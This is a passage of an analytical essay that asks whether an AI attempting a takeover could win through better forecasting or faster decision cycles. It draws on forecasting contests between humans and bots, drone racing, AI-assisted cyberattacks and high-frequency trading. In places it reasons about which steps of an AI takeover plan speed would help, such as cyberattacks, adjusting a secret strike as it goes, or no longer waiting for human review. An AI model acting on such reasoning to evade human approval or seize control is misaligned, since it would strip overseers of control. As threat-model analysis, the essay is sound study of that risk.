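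Some questions, like where the first bounce goes, are too easy for skill to matter. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) quotes advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He tells forecasters not to waste time on "clocklike" questions, where simple rules of thumb come close to the right answer, or on "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistical models fail. Effort helps most on the questions in between, which he calls the Goldilocks zone.

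An advantage in prediction is therefore most useful on questions that rivals can't answer but a better forecaster can. For an AI attempting a takeover, a large lead in forecasting could be decisive for one step of a plan and useless for another. The lead might help with a cyberattack that depends on how a network will respond over the next hour, but probably not with a scheme that depends on who will govern a country in 20 years.

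### Do distant goals reward intelligence less?

Barak and Edelman argue from this curve that the returns to processing information diminish as the horizon lengthens. An elaborate model beats a simple one by a wide margin at short horizons, but at long enough ones it does no better than a rule of thumb that takes only moderate skill to use. They conclude that AI would have an advantage mainly in short-term work, such as engineering, and little advantage in setting strategy for a company or a country. They say they haven't proved these claims but think them more likely true than false.

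Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about people. Their table gives the average scores of Swedish men in several occupations on the army's cognitive test, taken at about age 18, along with the men's earnings. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of Swedish politicians.

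| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

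Barak and Edelman treat the chief executives, members of parliament and mayors as the long-range decision-makers. These leaders score lower than the doctors and lawyers, although they earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of large firms score only about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Given how much companies pay these executives, Barak and Edelman find it implausible that they are choosing the wrong people.

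The table fits Barak and Edelman's claim less well if we compare the leaders with each other. They say that a horizon can be long in the number of people a decision involves as well as in time. By that measure, the head of a large firm has a longer horizon than the head of a small one, and should need less cognitive skill. But the scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Members of parliament likewise score higher than mayors.

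The division into short-term and long-term jobs is also questionable. A commenter on the essay objected that scientists often follow very long programs, such as the one Richard Hamilton outlined and Grigori Perelman later completed to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many executives, meanwhile, worry about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. Barak and Edelman's distinction depends partly on how soon anyone can judge the work. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but a company has to try a strategy to learn whether it works. This difference may matter more for how people learn a job than for how much intelligence the job rewards.

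Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, thinks the essay makes a good point but corrects it in two ways. One correction is that years are a poor measure of a forecasting horizon, because errors grow at very different rates in different systems. In the slowly churning rock beneath the Earth's crust, errors probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. In a chaotic part of the brain, they typically take less than a second. A ten-year plan that depends only on slow, predictable things may therefore be easier to forecast than a one-minute plan that depends on what someone happens to say.

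The other correction is about skill. Barak and Edelman say that beyond the horizon, moderate skill is enough for the best available performance, because a rule of thumb works as well as anything else. Heninger replies that good rules of thumb can be very hard to find and to use. In his view, the marginal benefit of intelligence declines, so each further bit of it improves performance less. If more intelligent candidates also tend to have less of something else that executives need, such as charisma, a company may sensibly choose someone less intelligent. The Swedish scores would then look as they do even though intelligence still helped.

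*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) offers some support for this explanation. It covers nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies, using their cognitive scores, noncognitive scores and height at age 18. They differed most from people in other highly skilled professions in noncognitive ability. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined. Companies seem to choose people who are fairly good in several ways over people who are extraordinary in one.

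Adams and colleagues also found that chief executives' pay rises with these traits in a nearly straight line. If returns diminished steeply within the normal human range, we might expect the line to flatten. But pay is only a rough measure of performance, and the correlations were fairly low. In a 2014 version of the study, they attributed less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay to the three traits.

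Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people may also avoid the job because they don't want the pressure and uncertainty, even for very high pay. If so, the scores partly reflect who applies.

All these explanations could be partly true, and the Swedish data can't separate them. The gap is also small. Doctors outscore the heads of large firms by 0.7 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Even if we knew that this gap had no effect on how well anyone ran a company, we would know little about a system that surpassed every human by a much larger one.

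Barak and Edelman's argument is more convincing as a claim about the curve, without the Swedish data. But past the horizon, the gap closes completely only if both sides have equally good rules of thumb. In weather forecasting they do, because both can use the historical average. A general or a chief executive has no such average and must decide which past wars or markets resemble the present one. An AI that had studied far more wars or markets might choose better, even if it couldn't predict any single event.

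## Forecasting contests between people and AI

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, a lot of the error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit. The essay, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes at length, predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

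If the ceiling on forecasting accuracy lies just above the human level, AI has almost no room for a lead. An AI that did much better than the best human forecasters would show that the ceiling is higher. Forecasting contests can test this because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. They measure only how well each side predicts, so we can learn little from them about what an AI could gain from being faster or doing more at once.

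### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true probability of q, given everything anyone could know beforehand, and a forecaster says p. The forecaster's average score will be

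q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, and (p − q)² is what the forecaster's own mistake adds. If the true probability q is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. On any single question, the worse forecaster gets the better score if the event doesn't happen, which has a 30% chance. They would need more than 300 such questions before the expected gap between them reached twice its standard error. Nobody can observe q, so a contest can't directly measure how much of anyone's error is irreducible.

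### Likely parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom Tetlock's research found to be unusually accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs it. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published figures such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar sites. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their answers are due.

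ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted score. Always answering 50% scores about 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

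In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable to one side 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment, since AI is well suited to looking up the figures behind a dataset question. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

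The comparison relies on forecasts the superforecasters gave in July 2024, while the AI systems have mostly answered later questions. The institute planned a new round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was particularly about teams.

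The superforecasters may also have had an easier or harder mix of questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, corrected for this on the market questions, and the superforecasters' score barely changed. This kind of correction can't show how well the same people would have done as a team.

### Professionals against bots on FutureEval

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, has a more recent human baseline. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the first months of the year. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Others were multiple choice or asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

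Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, so it wasn't simply picking bots that had been lucky on the other 99. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. For these questions, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the humans gave it 80% and the bots 70%, the bots score −13.4. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

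The table combines the earlier results in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with those for the summer from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
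| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20.03 if they gave the right answer a 57% chance when the professionals gave it 70%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 69.8%. The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so the result gives no reason to think either team was better. But it doesn't show that they were equal, because a true lead of five points for either side would also fit the data.

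The professionals still look stronger in some ways. In spring they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won, so the averages were close. The professionals also did better individually, taking nine of the top ten places in a ranking of single forecasters in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Pooling may help the bots more than the humans by canceling some of the bots' separate mistakes, but only if the bots are good. A pool of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

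### Can AI "equal or beat" the best people?

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament that anyone can enter. In June 2025 the best bot came 25th. In the next Cup, a bot from the startup Mantic placed eighth among 549 contestants, according to an article quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026, a bot from another startup, Preseen, came third behind two people.

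Bots were doing even better by the following summer. On August 20, 2026, eight days before the next Cup opened, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human, benshindel, had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup.

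But a high place in the Cup is weak evidence of skill. Ben Wilson, who compares AI with human forecasters for Metaculus, warned in 2025 that the Cup had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs. The rankings also change a lot. Midway through the summer of 2026, one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place, and only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 19, 2026), Scott Alexander of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cited ForecastBench and the Cup. Twelve days later, Wilson published the summer FutureEval results and stated in the title that the professionals had beaten the bots.

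Both statements are defensible because the human opponents were different. ForecastBench used superforecasters who worked separately in 2024, and the Cup was open to everyone, whereas FutureEval pooled the forecasts of ten current professionals. Wilson reports in his title which team had the higher average, but says in the article that the difference was not significant. The FutureEval result is therefore compatible with AI equaling top humans, but it doesn't support the claim that AI beats them. I think the better summary is still the one Alexander gave in July, that the best people and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

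### Can either side beat the market?

A prediction market is harder to beat than most individuals because its price combines the judgments of many bettors. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market in August 2026. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, which was necessary because a few of several hundred forecasters will appear to beat the market by luck.

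Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market by a statistically significant margin. Tested alone, each would pass the usual significance threshold, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is also fair to consider each result alone, because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

ForecastBench's market questions are also slightly harder than they sound, because the benchmark shows entrants one price but scores them against the price ten days later, which reflects more information. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9 on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both did better than that, but three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did not.

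Many AI systems seem to depend heavily on the market price. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 on market questions when given the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and the system's explanations cited market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

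In November 2025, a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater described an AI system called the AIA Forecaster. It matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of heavily traded questions, according to Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Yet combining its forecasts with the market price gave more accurate forecasts than the market price alone. This can happen if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an event's true probability is 60%, the market price implies 52% and the AI forecasts 70%. The AI is further off, but the average of the two, 61%, is closer than either.

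The AIA result suggests that some of the market's error could be reduced, because nothing could improve on prices that already reflected everything anyone could know. That counts against the strongest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which people have almost nothing left to gain. It doesn't refute their prediction, because a small improvement on the market isn't a meaningful lead over trained people. Startups' reported profits from betting don't establish such a lead either, since they may come largely from betting on many markets at once.

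### A ceiling or a crossing point

We would expect AI forecasters to be about level with people today whether or not prediction has a ceiling. If there is one just above the human level, they will stay about where they are. If it is much higher, they will keep improving, and 2026 will just be the year they passed people. The key question, according to an Economist article published in Croatian by Jutarnji list as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), is whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass.

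In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the best AI systems at about 31 points on a Metaculus scale, against 36 for top professionals, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. It proposes waiting to see whether this trend continues, and expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. Progress was less steady in FutureEval, where bots made no clear gains on the professionals in the first four tournaments, then nearly caught up by the fifth. The change from spring to summer 2026 was well within the range of chance (p = 0.784), so it is almost no evidence of whether progress has stopped.

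A large and lasting AI lead over professional teams would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because an AI that relies on market prices may level off near the market's accuracy even if much better forecasts are possible. The case for a ceiling would be stronger if forecasting scores stayed flat while newer models kept improving at other work, and if pooling human and AI forecasts no longer improved on either. It would also be stronger if systems that couldn't see market prices or each other's answers arrived at the same probabilities.

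The history of human forecasting gives some reason for caution about declaring a ceiling on accuracy. As Harford recounts, Tetlock reported in his 2005 book that political and economic experts predicted little better than chance. Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who did much better, which suggests that the experts' poor results were partly due to their own mistakes and not only to the unpredictability of events. Today's best forecasters may also be making mistakes that nobody has yet learned to avoid.

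### Conditional and long-range questions

In most of these contests, forecasters predict whether something will happen. To plan, an agent also has to know what would happen if it took one action rather than another. Forecasters call questions like "if A happens, how likely is B?" conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his November article, and the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

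Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They can't do this with an election, and success at forecasting Freeciv might not carry over to elections.

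There is even less evidence about long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on the wording. This agreement supports the AI forecasts only if the human is good at predicting events 14 years away, and nobody can score any of these answers until then.

According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts dispute that forecasting it poses a special problem. Alexander lists among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. But some AI experts have predicted the field's progress better than superforecasters did, according to Astral Codex Ten. At least part of the error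 was therefore avoidable, even though the best AI systems and the best general forecasters shared it.

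## Faster decision cycles

In a forecasting contest, people usually submit an answer and then wait for the result. In many other contests, they can look again and change course before the end. A driver on a winding road adjusts the steering about every second, so they only have to predict the car's path as far as the next adjustment, not ten minutes ahead.

A decision cycle is one round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. Someone with short cycles needs less foresight than someone with long ones, and in a chaotic system the difference can be very large.

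### Looking again instead of looking further

On Heninger's pinball machine, the error in the ball's predicted position grows fivefold with each bounce, and a prediction is useless once the error reaches 2 centimeters. Suppose the players may look at the ball every few bounces and then bet on where it will be at the next look. The table shows how precisely they must measure its position each time.

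| Bounces between looks | Largest error a player can afford at each look |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 millimeters |
| 2 | 0.8 millimeters |
| 4 | 0.03 millimeters |
| 8 | 50 nanometers |
| 12 | Less than the width of an atom |

A player who looks after every bounce can do as well with measurements nearly 80,000 times less precise than those of a player who looks every eight bounces. Even a huge gain in precision lets a forecaster predict only a little further ahead, so looking again a little sooner can serve the same purpose.

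Faster decisions help only if the player can get a fresh measurement and can still change course. Someone who has sold a house gains nothing by noticing the next day that prices have risen. An AI that had to rely entirely on a single secret strike would gain less from quick reactions than one that could adjust its plan as it went.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose one army takes an hour to complete a decision cycle and its opponent takes four. Scouts report to both at noon. The fast army moves at 1:00, sees what happened, and moves again at 2:00 and 3:00. The slow army is still working from the noon reports, so when it moves at 4:00, it responds to where the fast army was at noon, three moves ago. The fast army can then respond several times before the slow army moves again at 8:00.

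The slow army's information goes out of date for two reasons. First, conditions such as the weather change by themselves. If uncertainty about them doubles every hour, it has doubled when the fast army acts after one hour, and grown sixteenfold when the slow army acts after four. Second, the fast army's own moves change the situation, which would make the slow army's information out of date even if everything else were perfectly predictable.

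The fast army also sees four results for every one that the slow army sees, so it can correct its mistakes sooner. More rounds per day also give small gains more chances to add up. But the slow army can choose moves that don't depend on up-to-date information. If it digs trenches around a town, they will still be useful at 4:00 wherever the enemy has gone.

### Boyd's loop and its critics

The military version of this argument comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and influential military theorist. In briefings from the 1970s onward, Boyd divided the decision cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a sequence now known as the OODA loop. Orienting means using experience and existing beliefs to make sense of what one sees. Boyd argued that a side with a faster loop leaves its enemy responding to situations that no longer exist, until the enemy becomes confused and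 stops functioning as a unit.

Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15, a plane that could climb faster and fly higher. He thought the F-86 had the advantage because its pilot could see more and switch maneuvers more quickly. But many of the American pilots were more experienced than their opponents, so we can't tell from their record how much of the advantage came from switching maneuvers quickly.

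The historian Michael Hankins has criticized the loop as so general that supporters and opponents can both interpret it however they like. That makes it hard to test. Frans Osinga, who wrote a book-length study of Boyd, objects instead to the popular version, which reduces the theory to speed. Boyd stressed orientation, and an army that misunderstands its situation will only make its mistakes sooner if it decides faster. Other critics doubt that a theory of dogfights applies to whole wars, where supplies, industry and political will may matter more than quick decisions. North Vietnam, for example, defeated the United States by outlasting it.

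Osinga's objection matters for AI because one could think very fast and still misread people. The doubt about whole wars raises a different problem, since much of what happens in a war takes time no matter how fast anyone thinks.

### How much time faster thinking can save

Suppose that a share w of each human decision cycle consists of waiting for the world: for experiments to finish, goods to arrive or other people to reply. The remaining share, 1 − w, is thinking. If the whole cycle takes one unit of time and an AI thinks k times faster, its cycle takes

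w + (1 − w)/k.

The AI therefore completes 1/(w + (1 − w)/k) cycles for every human one. As k grows without limit, the thinking time approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/w. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | Speedup if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit |
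|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster makes a decision cycle about ten times faster if waiting originally took up 1% of it, but barely shortens the cycle if waiting took up 80%.

Delays that faster thinking can't shorten also limit how far speed can replace foresight. A company that needs three years to build a factory has to forecast demand at least three years ahead, even if it designs the factory in a second. If the wait is longer than the forecasting horizon, thinking faster can't make up for the missing forecast.

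Activities differ greatly in how much waiting they involve. The ordering below is a rough judgment based on what each one requires.

| Activity | What people wait for | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Almost nothing | Near zero |
| Writing software that a computer can test | The tests | Low |
| Negotiating a contract | The other side's replies | Medium to high |
| Developing a drug | Trials in patients | Very high |
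| Building a power station | Permits, deliveries and construction | Very high |

Faster decisions help much more in electronic trading than in vaccine development. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days, but US regulators authorized it about eleven months later, so designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the total time.

An AI might shorten its decision cycles by replacing some experiments with simulations, but only where its model is accurate enough to trust. It might also run many experiments at once, which produces more results per cycle but doesn't make any of them arrive sooner. If people stop reviewing its decisions, it no longer has to wait for their approval.

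### Drones against champion pilots

Drone racing is a good test of speed because both sides must obey the same physics. Human pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer the drone by remote control through a series of gates. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions, who had a week to practice on the track. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

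Swift's latency, the delay between an event and its response, was 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220. A drone flying at 22 meters per second travels about 0.9 meters before Swift responds and 4.8 meters before an expert pilot does. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. But 15 wins is weak evidence that Swift is better, because if it and its opponents were equally good, it would still win at least 15 races about 21% of the time.

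Of Swift's ten losses, four came from colliding with its opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from flying too slowly. It had not been trained to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail. It also did not account for its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it was ahead, whereas human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

Swift may have won partly by planning further ahead, not just by reacting faster. Human pilots plan up to one gate ahead, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimized its path over a longer period, which would explain its tighter turns. If they are right, the race results don't separate the effect of Swift's foresight from that of its shorter decision cycles.

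In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots and other AI teams. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat three human world champions in a row. In the semifinal it finished in 16.59 seconds, about 13% less than the fastest human time in the knockout rounds, 19.14 seconds. A small neural network updated the drone's motor commands 500 times a second, far more often than any person could. More frequent updates can't make the motors stronger, which may be partly why the margin wasn't larger.

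Two other AI drones recorded no finishing time in their quarterfinals and so lost to people who took 23 and 24 seconds. Delft's own controllers were also less reliable at higher speed. A cautious version that took about 23 seconds succeeded on 38 of 43 flights, while a version that took about 17 seconds succeeded on 5 of 7. The team traced both of the faster version's crashes to an overloaded motion sensor and found a way to correct for it. Delft's drone couldn't detect other drones, and in a separate race among four AI drones it flew into one and came third. It also relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas people adapt to new shapes without training.

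In the next final, in January 2026, the human world champion MinChan Kim beat TII Racing's AI drone by five races to four, after the drone hit a gate in the deciding race. A2RL, the league that runs the Abu Dhabi races, reported that TII's drone had set the fastest lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds. According to Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim often let the AI take an early lead and flew cleanly behind it. A TII researcher said that Kim could recover from a fall and the AI could not.

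Autonomous cars haven't caught up with the best human drivers even on speed. At a race in November 2025, the Technical University of Munich's car lapped about 1.6 seconds slower than a former Formula 1 driver, who took under a minute (TUM, 2025). Such cars were still a few seconds behind people in September 2026, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026).

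Today's racing drones are fast enough to beat human champions, but a single error can lose them the race. This is a flaw in particular machines, and a drone that could recover from a collision might win far more often. For now, faster cycles are a decisive advantage only for a competitor that can also cope when something goes wrong.

### Cyberattacks that were faster but not new

Waiting takes up much less of the cycle in computer networks, where nothing has to be built or shipped. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described the effect in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. In late September, nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match that summer's surge in software fixes.

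*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers with AI tools worked faster than others, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and could operate cheaply at scale. Weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. But none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no kind of ability they typically lacked. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency's judgment that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

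The rise in attacks supports the reply that an AI needs only to be better than its rivals. The attackers could try something, see whether it worked and try again, faster and more cheaply than people alone could, without having to predict distant events or invent anything. However, the NCSC's account doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of low cost, and more attacks don't necessarily cause proportionally more damage.

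The agency's judgment about prevention suggests how a slower side can survive. Once defenders fix a weakness, it stays fixed however quickly the attacker works, much as the slow army's trenches stay useful. Speed helps attackers mainly where defenders have put off fixing known problems, as many organizations have for years. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

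Defenders could use AI too, but they may have to wait for people more often. The NCSC's David Chismon made this argument in September, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker gets a clear signal of success and loses little by failing. A defender works on live systems, where a mistaken fix can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. This makes w in the formula larger for the defender. If human approval takes up half of a defender's cycle, even infinitely fast AI can only double the defender's speed, while an attacker who needs no approval has no such limit.

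The reassuring part of the November assessment may not last. On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Exposing fewer systems helps against attackers of any speed, but installing fixes within hours requires defenders to decide faster.

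## High-frequency trading: profit from speed in an unpredictable market

In a modern stock market, computers trade with other computers, so almost none of the decision cycle is spent waiting. Tomorrow's prices are very hard to predict because traders act on what they know, so today's prices already reflect most of it, and the next large move usually comes from news that nobody has yet. Even so, some firms make money almost every day by reacting faster than others. High-frequency trading firms use automated systems that can respond within millionths of a second, and they typically hold what they buy for seconds or minutes. If speed can make up for a lack of foresight in any field, it should do so in high-frequency trading.

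### A race for a stale price

A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell the same share and earns the small gap between its two prices. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, A and B. On B, a market maker offers to buy at £10.00 and to sell up to 1,000 shares at £10.02. Then a pension fund starts buying heavily on A, and the highest price that buyers will pay there jumps to £10.05. The market maker's offer to sell at £10.02 is now stale, meaning that it was set before the jump and is too low. Anyone who buys the 1,000 shares on B and sells them on A at £10.05 gains 3p a share, or £30.

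The table follows the next few moments in microseconds, or millionths of a second.

| Microseconds after the price moves on A | What happens |
|---|---|
| 100 | The news reaches the market maker and two fast firms, X and Y |
| 120 | Firm X's order reaches B and buys all 1,000 shares |
| 128 | The market maker's request to cancel its offer reaches B, too late |
| 131 | Firm Y's order reaches B and finds nothing left to buy |

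Firm X makes £30, and the market maker is £30 worse off than if it had sold at the new price. Firm Y gets nothing, although it saw the same news and was only 11 microseconds behind. The market maker would have lost nothing if its cancellation had arrived 10 microseconds sooner.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. Firm X only has to predict that buyers on A will still be paying £10.05 a fraction of a second later. It will have sold the shares by tomorrow, so its profit is the same whether the price is then £9 or £11.

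The market maker passes some of its loss on to ordinary investors. If it also trades 10,000 shares a day with them, it needs to earn an extra 0.3p per share to recover the £30, so it will tend to offer slightly worse prices.

Real races often begin with a price change far away. When the price of futures (contracts tied to the later value of a stock index) jumps in Chicago, traders around the world race to trade related funds and shares. Light travels about 3 kilometers in 10 microseconds, so firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space near exchanges.

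The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that the exchanges' rules create these races. An exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and used identical computers, one firm's order would still be handled first, and that firm would make the profit.

### 2.2 billion messages from London

Ordinary market records show who traded but not who tried and failed, so researchers could not see who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with data that a British regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange about companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed orders and cancellations that came too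 late.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went after the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. A typical stock in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, it would have had fewer than four.

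The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average gap was 79 microseconds. For a typical FTSE 100 stock, all of a day's races together lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for about a fifth of the day's trading. The expert drone pilots in Swift's races took 220 milliseconds to react, nearly 2,800 times as long as the average trading race.

Six firms accounted for over 80% of both the wins and the losses. The most successful firm won only 21% of FTSE 100 races and was the first loser in another 18%. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Chance decides some races between the fastest firms, but much slower firms rarely win this way. Participants outside the top six won about a fifth of the races and supplied 58% of the trading volume that race winners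 took.

The average race was worth about half a tick per share, or roughly £2 in total. A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues measured the profit by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices a short time later.

| Time after the race | Average profit per share, FTSE 100 (ticks) | Races that show a loss, all stocks |
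|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.24 | About 20% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.31 | 20% |
| 1 second | 0.39 | 22% |
| 10 seconds | 0.48 | 29% |

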